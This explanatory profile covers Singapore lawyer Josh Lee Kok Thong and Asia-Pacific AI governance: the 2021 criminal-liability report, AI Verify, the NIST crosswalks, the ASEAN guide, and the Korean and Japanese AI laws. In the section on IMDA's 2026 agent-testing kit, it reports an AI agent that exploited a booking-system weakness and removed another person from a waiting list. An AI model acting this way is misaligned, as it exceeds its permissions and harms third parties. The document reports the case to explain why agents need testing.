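# Josh Lee Kok Thong on AI governance and regulation in the Asia-Pacific

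## Josh Lee Kok Thong and the Future of Privacy Forum's Asia-Pacific office

Josh Lee Kok Thong is a Singapore lawyer and former government policymaker who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence and personal data in Asia. Since July 2022 he has led the Asia-Pacific office of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington-based non-profit that works on data protection and new technology. The office (FPF APAC) follows AI and data policy in the region, compares governments' rules and explains them to companies and regulators.

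Those governments govern AI in different ways. Singapore relies on soft law, meaning guidelines, frameworks and standards that a government publishes but does not enforce with penalties. In February 2024 it had binding laws on data protection and online safety but no AI-specific regulation or dedicated AI agency, according to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). South Korea and Japan have since passed AI statutes. Data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect, use, share and transfer information about identifiable people, applies to AI in many countries because developers train their systems on such information. A company that sells one AI product across the region therefore faces different rules in each country. Much of Lee's work concerns interoperability, where work done to meet one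 country's framework also counts towards another's, even though the rules differ.

### Career

Lee earned his first law degree from Singapore Management University in 2015 and joined the Singapore Bar the next year, according to TechLaw.Fest's conference profile, *Mr Josh Lee Kok Thong*. He practised as an international disputes lawyer, then spent about five years in government. As an assistant director for legal policy at the Ministry of Law, he worked on criminal and civil law reform, especially on technology and online harms. He then managed AI governance policy at the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which supervises and enforces Singapore's data protection law. He spent three years there and helped draft the country's Model AI Governance Framework, a soft-law guide for companies that use AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Announces new APAC Director* (2022).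 He earned a master's degree in law from Berkeley in 2022, and FPF hired him that summer. He also teaches AI law, policy and ethics as an adjunct professor at Singapore Management University, and he co-founded LawTech.Asia, an online publication on law and technology.

### The report on criminal liability

Lee's most sustained piece of legal argument dates from before he joined FPF, and it is not immediately clear how much of it is his. His staff biography, Future of Privacy Forum's *Josh Lee Kok Thong*, says he authored a law reform report on criminal liability and AI. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) names no single author. It lists eleven members of a subcommittee, including Lee, with a judge as one of the two chairs. It also names an editor and thanks two university researchers for help with the writing. Both accounts can be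 true if Lee was the main drafter, but the opinions are the subcommittee's.

Criminal law normally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it, and decisions that one human would once have made are now divided among the manufacturer, software developer, owner and user. The subcommittee reasoned that whether anyone should be prosecuted depends on how severe the harm could be, how automated the system is and how closely a human oversees it. It took its categories of oversight from the PDPC framework that Lee had helped to draft. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision, a human "over the loop" supervises and can adjust the process, and when the human is "out of the loop", the system decides and acts alone.

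The subcommittee readily accepted that anyone who deliberately uses an AI system to hurt someone should be liable. Existing offences cover much of this. A hacker who alters a system's model so that it causes damage would probably break the Computer Misuse Act, and the Penal Code's provisions on dangerous weapons look wide enough to cover a drone that someone has programmed to shoot. But if a person blocks a machine's sensors so that it collides with something, the Computer Misuse Act does not seem to apply, and the Penal Code offence of using criminal force covers injury, fear or annoyance but not financial loss. For deliberate harm, the subcommittee did recommend reviewing the statutes and filling the gaps.

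Most of the report deals with harm that nobody intended. The obvious basis for liability is criminal negligence, which under the Penal Code means doing what a reasonable person would not do, or failing to do what a reasonable person would. But nobody can say with confidence what a reasonable person would do with a system that keeps learning. The subcommittee's example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abuse from Twitter users and repeated it. It is unclear whether the deployer must watch such a bot continuously and shut it down when it misbehaves, and whether there would still be any point in deploying it if so. Courts could settle a standard case by case, but developers would not know it in advance. Parliament could set one for specific uses such as self-driving cars, but hardly for every use of AI.

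So the subcommittee considered other options, including making the AI system itself a legal person, as a company is. Prosecutors would then not have to find out which component or supplier caused the harm. The subcommittee decided against this because it was unclear how a sentence would deter a machine, and because the people behind the machine could use its legal personality to avoid responsibility themselves. The objection was based on the technology of the time, and a footnote cited some consensus among experts that artificial general intelligence was at least two decades away. That forecast looks much less reliable in 2026, so this part of the argument most needs to be reconsidered.

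Another option came from the Penal Code Review Committee, which outlined two offences for computer programs in 2018. One would punish people who make, alter or use a program so rashly or negligently that it endangers life or is likely to injure someone, even if no one is hurt. The other would punish people who have a program under their care and knowingly fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm it is likely to cause. Each would carry up to a year in prison, a fine of up to S$5,000, or both. Such offences help to identify who must answer for the harm, but they don't resolve the original difficulty of deciding what counts as negligent. The subcommittee advised limiting any such offences to specific high-risk uses, or spelling out the duties in the statute. The 2018 committee had thought legislation premature, partly because no other country had such rules and Singapore might deter AI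 companies by going first.

The remaining model came from workplace safety law, which in Singapore requires employers to take whatever measures are reasonably practicable to keep their workers safe. If the same duty fell on whichever company is best placed to prevent an AI system's failures, prosecutors would not have to trace the exact cause of a death. Once they showed a prima facie breach, the company would have to show that it had done what it reasonably could. The duty would cover more cases in which someone dies and no individual is at fault, but it would place a heavy burden on defendants. The subcommittee thought this burden might be justified in exceptional cases, where the risk of serious harm is acute and the public strongly wants someone held to account.

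The report endorsed none of these models for unintended harm, and the Singapore Academy of Law also states on its project page that the report does not favour one approach. But the subcommittee leaned towards regulatory, non-criminal responses, such as improvement notices, civil fines and suspended approvals, which it expected to be preferred for most breaches. It repeatedly raised the concern that criminal liability would discourage innovation, but did not measure how large that effect might be. It also backed research into tools that explain AI decisions, as well as standards for "robust, transparent and replicable testing". AI Verify, the voluntary testing scheme that Singapore later built, is similar in spirit.

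### Three shifts and a "centrist position"

In *Meet Josh Lee Kok Thong, FPF Asia Pacific's Managing Director*, an interview FPF published when he arrived, Lee described three shifts under way in the region. The demographic shift was the growth of large, young populations who are comfortable with digital services and more careful about what happens to their information. He expected them to push governments to adopt or update data protection law. The technological shift was Chinese work on AI and blockchain, Korean and Japanese investment in the future of the web, and financial technology in Hong Kong and Southeast Asia, all of which use data and so depend on public trust. The regulatory shift is the most interesting given what came later. Lee said regulators had become more aware of the risks and benefits of new technology, more concerned with balancing data use against protection, and more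 confident in taking their own approach to regulation.

He gave no figures for any of this, and the interview took place months before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't discuss generative AI. The claim about confident regulators is in some tension with his office's mission. If each government builds its own model, interoperability gets harder, and Lee said the changes were adding to regulatory uncertainty.

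He then claimed that FPF holds a "centrist position" that focuses "not on what appears good or bad, but on what is objectively important". In his account, FPF helps regulators think through why, how and when to regulate, and leaves the final decision to them. This describes a working style clearly enough, but it is weaker as a claim to objectivity, because choosing which facts are important is already a judgement. Two advisers who never called anything good or bad would still brief a minister differently if one put compliance costs first and the other started with people whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan.

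### What the office does, and who pays

FPF opened the Singapore office in August 2021, almost a year before Lee took over. The PDPC hosted the office's inaugural event, according to FPF's page *The Asia-Pacific Team*. Staff track new laws, talk to networks of regulators and contribute to working groups of the G20, APEC and ASEAN. With the Asian Business Law Institute, a subsidiary of the Singapore Academy of Law, they produced reports on the role of consent in the data protection laws of 14 jurisdictions. That project was already under way when Lee joined. FPF has continued to work with the Singapore authorities. According to its *FPF at PDP Week 2025* (2025), Lee hosted a workshop on generative AI for about 200 people in July 2025, which FPF ran jointly with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the other public body behind Singapore's AI governance tools.

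FPF promises that the office will be strictly neutral between actors, countries and models of regulation. It states that it does not lobby or represent or defend its members' interests. Companies can, however, join an Asia-Pacific Council, whose members meet regularly, hear from experts and advise on the office's activities. FPF does not name the council's members on that page.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) publishes its membership prices. A company that pays $100,000 or more a year gets a seat on every regional council and strategic guidance from FPF's leaders on public policy. A company that pays $50,000 gets a seat on one regional council, and members at $35,000 can add one for an extra fee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) reports more than 220 member organisations, US government research grants, and money from the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg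 Initiative for its work on young people's privacy. ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* reproduces tax filings that show revenue of $9.1 million and spending of $13.2 million in 2023. Contributions made up 91.7% of the revenue, but the published summary does not divide them between companies, foundations and government, and it gives no separate figure for Asia. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) had sections headed "Supporters" and "Financials", but the contents page of the 2024 report lists neither.

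None of this shows that a member has ever dictated a sentence of FPF's work. But FPF can be neutral between countries and still have a view, and in the same annual report it calls itself a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy". In September 2024, Lee and his colleague Dominic Paulger warned in a *Korea IT Times* opinion piece that fragmented AI rules could complicate compliance for businesses and impede the development and adoption of AI. They may well be right, but one would expect the same worry from companies that operate in many countries, which are the companies that pay for council seats.

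Critics in the United States have challenged FPF's independence. When it launched in 2008 with AT&T's money, an advertising lobbyist quoted in eWeek's *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack* called it a shill for its sole funder, and the American Civil Liberties Union mocked it in *Telecoms Fund Their Own Privacy Group ROFLMAO*. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, chairman of the US Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to FPF's chief executive that billing itself as a mediator "doesn't mean it lacks a point of view", and demanded the names of any registered lobbyists on its staff. In the partisan letter, Cruz attacked FPF for supporting the Biden administration's AI policy and discussed federal grants and state bills, but he did not raise the work of its Singapore office, which opened more than a decade after the early attacks.

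Lee's old job matters more than any of this to a reader who wants to know how well Singapore governs AI, because he helped write the framework on which the country's later tools build. In June 2024, his present employer gave its first Global Responsible AI Leadership Award to the Government of Singapore, for work that Future of Privacy Forum (2024) called "prominent, pragmatic, and respected". Singapore's AI governance circle is also small. Yeong Zee Kin, who sat with Lee on the law reform subcommittee, is a former senior IMDA official who heads the Singapore Academy of Law. He also sits on the leadership council of FPF's AI centre, alongside executives from Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Rajah & Tann Singapore supports FPF's office under an administrative arrangement, and Lee is an adviser to Rajah & Tann Asia. Lee is a very good source on how Singapore's tools work and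 what their designers wanted. But in judging whether the tools have made AI systems any safer, he is close to assessing his own work, so evidence from outside that circle should count for more.

### Telling Lee's view from his office's

Lee's signed writing is the best evidence of what he thinks, though the bylines need checking because he co-wrote some of it, including a piece with Paulger. FPF's staff page lists posts under his name on cross-border data transfers, a symposium of data protection authorities in Japan, and how AI Verify maps onto an American framework. Explanatory posts like these show which topics he finds worth explaining, but not that he approves of what they describe unless he says so.

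Interviews rank close behind, though in the 2022 one FPF was introducing its own new director. Talks vary more. He spoke at five of the eight conference sessions in IAPP's *Josh Lee Kok Thong* and moderated the other three, and a moderator's questions commit him to very little. The surviving record of a talk is often the host's account. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Data Protection and AI in APAC* (2025), on a seminar he gave that March, is largely a note of thanks. At the April 2022 webinar on the criminal liability report, advertised in LawNet's *Civil and Criminal Liability arising from Robotics and AI* (2022), he presented the report's questions in public, but alongside two other members of the subcommittee.

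Most FPF APAC publications, including its 2024 report on generative AI, have several authors. As head of the office, Lee is responsible for these reports and presumably would not release one he thought badly wrong, but that doesn't mean he wrote them. Some of the office's positions also predate him: it took up convergence and interoperability in 2021, before he came to FPF via Berkeley. When a report carries only his colleagues' names, its views are FPF APAC's, and they count as Lee's only if he has also signed or stated them himself.

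## Singapore's voluntary AI testing and its links to foreign frameworks

### Why Singapore chose a light touch

*AI Verify*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum in June 2023, attributes Singapore's reliance on soft law partly to the government's desire for AI to drive the economy and its fear that heavy regulation would deter innovation and investment. The other reason is Singapore's size, which makes it likely to be a "price-taker rather than a price-setter" in global debates about AI rules. In economics, a price-taker is a seller too small to move the market price. On this view, Singapore would do better to build something practical on principles that others had already accepted than to invent principles that no larger country would adopt.

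Singapore has little influence over international rules, which explains why it borrowed its principles but not why it left them voluntary, since a small country can copy a binding law as easily as a voluntary code. The economic argument has to explain that choice.

Lee probably wrote this explanation, since it appears on his author page on FPF's site. But that page also includes Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a guest post that he only edited, so it is safest to attribute the arguments to FPF APAC.

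In 2019 Singapore launched the Model AI Governance Framework, which Lee had helped to draft, and revised it in 2020. The framework is for private companies that deploy AI and doesn't cover how developers build the systems. Its two principles are that AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that human well-being and safety should come first. Its practical advice covers who inside the company is responsible, how much human involvement each decision needs, how the company manages its data and models, and what it tells the people affected. Companies set the level of human involvement by considering how likely and how severe any harm would be. For example, a film recommender can safely run by itself, but a doctor should make the final decision when a system helps to diagnose cancer.

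Singapore also published a self-assessment checklist and two volumes of case studies. But a company's assessment of itself is weak evidence. By 2020, the European Commission was planning a binding AI law that could apply to companies outside Europe. FPF APAC linked Singapore's next step to the planned law and to growing consumer demand for trustworthy AI systems.

### How AI Verify works

IMDA and the PDPC launched AI Verify in May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", a basic version for companies to try out. It consists of a testing framework, which lists what to check, and a software toolkit, which runs the technical tests and records the other checks. A company tests its own system on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand over its code or training data. The framework groups eleven principles under five pillars. The company runs technical tests on the model for some principles, and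 for most it does a process check, looking for documents such as a written policy or a risk assessment.

| Pillar | Principles, and how companies assessed them in the first version |
|---|---|
| Transparency on the use of AI | Transparency (documents) |
| Understanding how a model reaches a decision | Explainability (technical tests and documents); reproducibility (documents) |
| Safety and resilience | Safety (documents); security (nothing yet); robustness (technical tests and documents) |
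| Fairness | Fairness (technical tests and documents); data governance (nothing yet) |
| Human management and oversight | Accountability (documents); human agency and oversight (documents); inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being (nothing yet) |

So only three of the eleven principles involved any test of the AI system itself.

Each principle has testable criteria, which are the things a company should be able to show. Each criterion has a process (the steps to carry out) and a metric (what the company measures or documents). The last layer is the threshold, the value that would count as good enough, but the first version had none. FPF explained that AI systems, their uses and the methods for testing them were all changing quickly, and that IMDA planned to add thresholds for particular contexts as more companies used the tool.

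Suppose a lender wants to test the explainability of a model that predicts how likely each applicant is to default. One criterion is that the developer can help users understand what drives the model. The process is to work out how much each input contributes to the prediction, and the metric comes from a tool such as SHAP, an open-source program in the toolkit. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the prediction when an input is added, with inputs added one at a time in every possible order.

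Say the model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant and 26% for one particular woman, using only her missed payments and her postcode. The prediction would be 18% with the missed payments alone and 14% with the postcode alone. If the missed payments go in first, they add 8 points and the postcode adds another 8. If the postcode goes in first, it adds 4 and the missed payments add 12. Averaged over the two orders, the missed payments add 10 points and the postcode adds 6, which together account for the whole gap between 10% and 26%.

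The lender also does a process check, which may require a document explaining why it chose this model over a simpler one and what risks and trade-offs it considered. The toolkit then produces a report with the test results and a checklist of which documents exist.

This is useful because an executive who didn't know postcodes mattered so much might well want to change the model. But the report doesn't include a judgment on whether 6 points is too many, because there is no threshold. It also doesn't establish that the woman's risk really is 26%, or that her postcode isn't a proxy for her ethnicity. The fairness test might detect such a proxy, but the lender chooses which sensitive attributes to test. A ticked box shows only that the document exists, even if its reasoning is poor.

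FPF APAC acknowledged that using AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is free from risk or bias, or that it is "safe" or "ethical". In June 2023 it described the tool as helping companies "attempt to objectively and verifiably demonstrate" responsible use, but its summary that October omitted the words "attempt to". The June wording was better because AI Verify allows third-party testing but does not require it. If a company runs the test itself on data it chose, outsiders can verify the result only if someone independent can repeat the work.

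### The crosswalk with the American framework

The October post was about a crosswalk, a document that matches the items of one governance framework to those of another. IMDA had worked on it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency that issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions. Organisations "govern" by setting up policies and responsibilities, "map" the context and possible effects of a system, "measure" its risks, and "manage" them by deciding which to deal with first.

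The resulting document, NIST (2023), is a three-page table that lists NIST's categories beside the matching parts of AI Verify. The matches are not one-to-one. For example, AI Verify's process Accountability 9.1.1 appears under both Govern 4, which concerns a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, and Govern 5, which concerns engagement with the people and organisations involved. In its October post, *Explaining the Crosswalk*, the Future of Privacy Forum's APAC office said this was because NIST's text is a guide to managing risk, while AI Verify is a way to test a system and the practices around it.

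The lender could use the table to see where its explainability work fits. Explainability 2.1 appears under Map 2, which covers categorising the system, and Measure 2, which covers evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. But Measure 2 draws on all eleven of AI Verify's principles, so the lender's explainability work would meet only a small part of it.

The crosswalk leaves out the technical tests because NIST has no testing toolkit to map them to. This is slightly odd, since the testing software is the most distinctive part of AI Verify, and the crosswalk covers only the process checks. FPF APAC pointed out that the tests can still help. For example, NIST suggests explaining a system by methods that include "feature importance", which the lender's SHAP figures measure.

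FPF APAC concluded that the crosswalk "shows that practical international cooperation in AI governance and regulation is possible", and that its relevance to organisations active in both countries "cannot be overstated". Cooperation is clearly possible, since the two governments compared their frameworks item by item and agreed on a result. According to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), neither government had completed a joint mapping with another before.

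But the crosswalk's practical relevance is easy to overstate, because both frameworks are voluntary and mapping one onto the other gives neither legal force. No American regulator has to accept an AI Verify report because of the crosswalk, and the lender would still have to comply with American fair-lending law. Neither government checks whether a company that claims to follow both frameworks does so. Because nobody enforces either framework, they are interoperable only in a weak sense. A company that already wanted to follow both can avoid doing some of the same work twice, but FPF APAC gave no estimate of how much time or money that saves.

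### Three conditions for success

In June 2023, FPF APAC argued that AI Verify would need wider recognition and adoption to succeed. It said companies had to be able to use the tool at little or no cost, IMDA had to convince them of its value, and the tool had to stay relevant to foreign rules. More than three years later, the results have been mixed.

Singapore met the condition on cost, at least for the software. That same month it made the toolkit open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it with outside contributors, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI standards* (2023). Companies previously had to register for the pilot. They still have to pay staff to prepare data, run tests and collect documents, which may be a much bigger obstacle for a small firm than a licence fee.

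The tool's value is harder to judge. FPF APAC wanted IMDA to show that it was technically sound, protected confidential information, and worked on more and newer kinds of AI. The original toolkit handled only conventional models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, like the lender's. It couldn't test generative AI, which produces text or images and which companies were adopting very quickly. The eleven principles now cover generative AI too, and in January 2026 Singapore released a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models, such as chatbots. The same month it launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

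In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for testing such agents, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). One incident that IMDA's chief executive cited shows why agents need different tests. While booking a gym class for someone in Australia, an agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had completed its task could easily have missed this. The kit therefore has testers examine the whole course of a task, including which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, and whether it kept to its permissions.

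IMDA also announced the first five firms accredited to test other companies' AI systems, which partly addresses the weakness of self-testing. The accreditation lasts one year and covers specific skills, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), and an accredited firm may not be competent to test every kind of system. Companies do not have to hire a tester.

IMDA's release of new tools shows that it is responsive, but not that the tools work. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reported that AI Verify had attracted the interest of more than 50 companies in its first year, though interested companies may not have used it. Lee advises the firm. A public count of how many systems companies have tested, or how many they changed or withdrew as a result, is hard to find.

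Independent assessment is also scarce. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) offer what they call an outline analysis of Singapore's framework. They do not measure whether tested systems fail less often, and all three work at Singapore Management University, where Lee teaches. The best evidence would compare failures in similar systems with and without testing. Until someone does this, the condition on value remains unproven.

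Singapore has worked hardest on making its tests relevant to foreign rules. In May 2025 a second crosswalk, NIST (2025), linked AI Verify to NIST's guidance on generative AI. It is much more detailed than the first, mapping individual recommended actions rather than broad categories. Even so, Accountability 9.1.1 alone is matched to more than a dozen NIST actions, which suggests that many of the matches are loose. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Singapore as the provider, and NIST reviews such submissions before posting them. This gives Singapore some recognition but falls well short of a US government commitment to accept its tests.

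In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies have their AI applications tested in real-world pilots. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*, the organisers aligned it with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation) and the G7's Hiroshima Process code for AI developers. IMDA also drew on the sandbox's work for the kit on agents.

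All of these foreign texts are voluntary too. FPF APAC's list of foreign frameworks began with the EU AI Act, which is binding, and neither NIST crosswalk helps a company prove that it complies with the Act. The condition is therefore largely unmet for binding laws, although it is met for voluntary frameworks.

An international standard may be a more promising route. In April 2026 IMDA and another government agency proposed one for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Regulators elsewhere could write such a standard into their own rules, which they are unlikely to do with a Singaporean toolkit. By proposing it, Singapore is also trying to set at least one international norm rather than only accepting those set by others.

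Singapore's policy of avoiding AI regulation, which FPF APAC explained in 2023, is now under review and may not last. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, compared AI to civil aviation, where hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and wrote that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. The next month the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses as systems grow more autonomous* (2026). For now the government says existing guidelines apply to AI agents, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026). The PDPC likewise issued guidelines, in July 2026, on personal data in generative AI.

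### "Digitally familiar, not digitally savvy"

Lee explained most clearly what he thinks standards are for in a late-2025 interview with The Peak, *For Josh Lee Kok Thong, Singapore's effortless digital habits obscure a real issue*. He argued that many Singaporeans are "digitally familiar, not digitally savvy", meaning that they use technology easily without knowing how it works. He had noticed this in his law students, who moved comfortably between platforms but struggled to explain where their data went. He thought companies confuse the two when they assume that staff who are at ease with Slack are ready to use AI responsibly. His examples included Samsung engineers who uploaded internal source code to a public AI tool. Lee blamed such failures on a lack of structured governance, including poor training and managers who buy systems without understanding how they handle data.

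He then praised two Singaporean documents because "they move the conversation from compliance to capability". They were IMDA's guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations learn from data without seeing it, and Singapore Standard 714, on building data protection into products. He was not commenting on AI Verify, but the idea also applies to AI testing. For example, a lender that runs SHAP learns something about its model that it would not have learned by signing a declaration.

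Lee's argument also exposes a weakness in AI Verify, although he didn't apply it that way. He warned that governance becomes a checklist exercise if people do not understand why it matters, and much of AI Verify is a checklist. A company could assemble every document on it and learn very little. He also said that boards which don't understand the systems they buy "can't set meaningful oversight", and a test report won't help a board that can't interpret it. In the interview, Lee supports his diagnosis with anecdotes and a survey on scams, but gives no evidence that Singapore's standards have made companies more capable.

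### The ASEAN Guide

Whatever its effects at home, Singapore's Model Framework has succeeded as a template. In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which then had ten member states, published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (ASEAN, 2024). The guide's four components match the four areas of Singapore's framework in name and order, and it uses the same three levels of human involvement. Two of its six case studies come from Singapore's government. The structure is plainly Singapore's, though ASEAN cites the Singaporean framework as an example of existing guidance and says the drafters also referred to texts from UNESCO and the EU.

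The guide is voluntary, like ASEAN's model contract clauses for data transfers, and it does not replace any national law. *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) presents it as part of an effort to catch up after other parts of the world had introduced more compulsory rules. The guide originally covered only conventional AI, and ASEAN added an expanded version for generative AI in January 2025.

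Lee has defended both versions in an article written with Huang for LawTech.Asia, which Lee co-founded. They argue that Southeast Asian governments should not simply copy the EU, China or the United States, because the region already has guides that reflect its "economic, social and cultural realities". Building on the same guides would also make the governments' rules more compatible, in their view. Huang and Lee accept that each country must adapt the guides to its own laws and attitudes to risk, and should borrow selectively from abroad. Lee wrote in a personal capacity, so the article does not commit FPF to these views.

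Huang and Lee make a good point about shared foundations, since ten governments that start from one text will probably end up with more compatible rules than ten that start from nothing. Their claim that the guide suits the region is weaker. Its core comes from a framework written for companies in Singapore, by far the richest country in the group, and it isn't obvious that the same advice suits a regulator in Laos with few staff and little money. They don't mention where the four components came from, or that Lee helped to draft the original. Huang was Google's head of AI policy for the Asia-Pacific, and a large AI company has obvious reasons to prefer voluntary guidance that is similar everywhere. None of this makes them wrong, but a reader would want to know it.

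Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore have kept their AI frameworks voluntary, according to Fulcrum's *What is shaping artificial intelligence AI governance policies in Southeast Asia*, but in December 2025 Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia to move to a formal AI law.

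## The South Korean and Japanese AI laws compared

South Korea and Japan both passed AI laws before Vietnam did, and FPF APAC published an analysis of each in 2025. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* ends by thanking Lee, Paulger and a third contributor, so other people probably wrote it. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* refers to a single unnamed author and credits two interns with help on the first draft. Lee may be that author, but the post doesn't confirm it, and neither analysis is among the three posts displayed on his FPF staff page. The views in both are therefore FPF APAC's.

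### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which FPF calls the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, after a subcommittee merged 20 bills. Part of the Act promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and small companies. The rest places duties on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI systems or offer products built on them.

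Most operators have few duties. The heaviest ones apply to high-impact AI. A system counts as high-impact only if it is used in a listed field, such as healthcare, energy, education or public decision-making, and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A chatbot that reminds patients about appointments is used in healthcare but would probably not meet the second condition.

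Operators must decide before launch whether their system is high-impact, and they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If it is, they must manage its risks, protect users, have people oversee it and keep records. They must also plan how to explain its results, including the main criteria behind a decision and an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. The Act only requires them to "endeavor" to assess the system's effects on basic rights, but government agencies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment, which FPF APAC considered a relatively novel incentive.

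The transparency duties cover all generative AI as well as high-impact AI. Operators must tell users in advance that a product uses either, and must label the output of generative systems. If a synthetic image, voice or video is hard to distinguish from reality, users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made it. Artists get some flexibility so that a label doesn't spoil the work.

Separate safety duties apply to any system trained with a very large amount of computation, whatever its purpose. Its operator must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents and report to the ministry. The Act left the threshold to a presidential decree. The ministry's draft of September 2025 set it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, over the whole of training, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF.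 A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take just over three years to reach that total.

The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. FPF APAC thought that even an indirect effect might be enough, which could give the Act a broader reach than the EU's. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country. Under the draft decree, a company would need one if its annual revenue exceeded 1 trillion won, its AI revenue exceeded 10 billion won, or it averaged more than a million Korean users a day.

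Unlike the EU, South Korea does not ban any use of AI. It also exempts systems that serve only national defence or security.

The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. ITIF lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to appoint a required representative, failing to tell users about the AI, and disobeying a ministry order. An operator that never writes a risk plan can therefore be fined only if the ministry orders it to comply and it refuses. The ministry can also order a company to stop an unlawful practice immediately, which would probably worry a company that depends on one product much more than a $21,000 fine.

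### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most provisions took effect on 4 June, as FPF APAC noted, and the Act came into full effect on 1 September, according to *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (CSIS). It is a "basic law", a Japanese type of statute that sets principles and directs government policy but leaves detailed rules for companies to other laws. FPF APAC explained the Act as a response to weak investment. Japan ranked twelfth for private AI investment, and its government wanted to make it the "most AI-friendly country". Only one of the Act's five principles, transparency, is mainly about protecting people from misuse. The others concern consistency with existing national policy, promotion of AI, coordination from research to practical use, and international leadership.

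Japan's Act has no category for high-risk or high-impact systems. According to FPF APAC, its only direct obligation on businesses is a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. White & Case reads the Act more strictly in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. It says businesses need only make reasonable efforts to use AI to improve their work, but "must also comply" with policies that the government makes under the Act. FPF APAC worked from a machine translation, so the law firm's reading probably deserves more weight. In practice the difference is small, since neither found a penalty for companies that refuse.

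The prime minister chairs the Act's main institution, the AI Strategy Headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. The Headquarters draws up the national Basic AI Plan and can ask any organisation for help. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved.

Citing Japanese news reports, FPF APAC said the government would probably be able to publish the names of offending companies in serious cases, and that the damage to their brands might be a "powerful deterrent". The Act itself sets out no explicit penalties.

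In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) makes the best case that such pressure works. Japanese companies tend to follow guidelines because they fear a bad reputation, the loss of government support or a stricter law later. Leading companies often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes the guidelines awkward for them to ignore. Yoshinaga adds that Japan has binding laws for particular sectors, including rules on algorithmic trading and self-driving cars. But she gives no figures on compliance. Naming a company should also work much better against a famous consumer brand than against a little-known software supplier.

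Japan's government published guidelines on the appropriate use of AI on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet approved the Basic AI Plan four days later. FPF APAC had called the Act "the beginning, not the end, of the conversation", because the plan could introduce many new initiatives. White & Case reports a draft AI budget of 502.7 billion yen for fiscal 2026, including 455.9 billion for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI and 1.1 billion for governance. Writing rules costs much less than building models, so the budget makes the imbalance between promotion and governance look larger than it is. The government must revise the plan at least once a year, and the Act allows it to propose stricter laws.

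### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a Singapore company with a turnover of €1 billion sells employers in Seoul, Tokyo and Berlin a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs and recorded interviews. The tool was trained on past hiring decisions, and it gives women lower scores for career breaks.

In South Korea the tool would probably count as high-impact. The Act's list of fields includes evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and gives hiring and loan screening as examples, though FPF APAC's summary does not mention hiring. The company would also have to deal with the Korean data protection authority, whose role the Act doesn't mention.

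In Japan, the tool falls into no special category. The December 2025 guidelines cover overseas businesses and recommend managing AI according to its risks, but Komatsu notes in *AI Regulation in Japan* that they are not legally binding. If rejected applicants complained, the government could investigate and advise the company, and might name it publicly.

The EU AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but most of the duties on them do not apply yet. EU legislators have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The EU's transparency duties and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, according to 이 and 남 (2026), *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

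| | South Korea | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for the hiring tool | Risk plan, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records | Cooperation with government policy | Risk management, checks on training data, logs, human oversight, assessment before sale |
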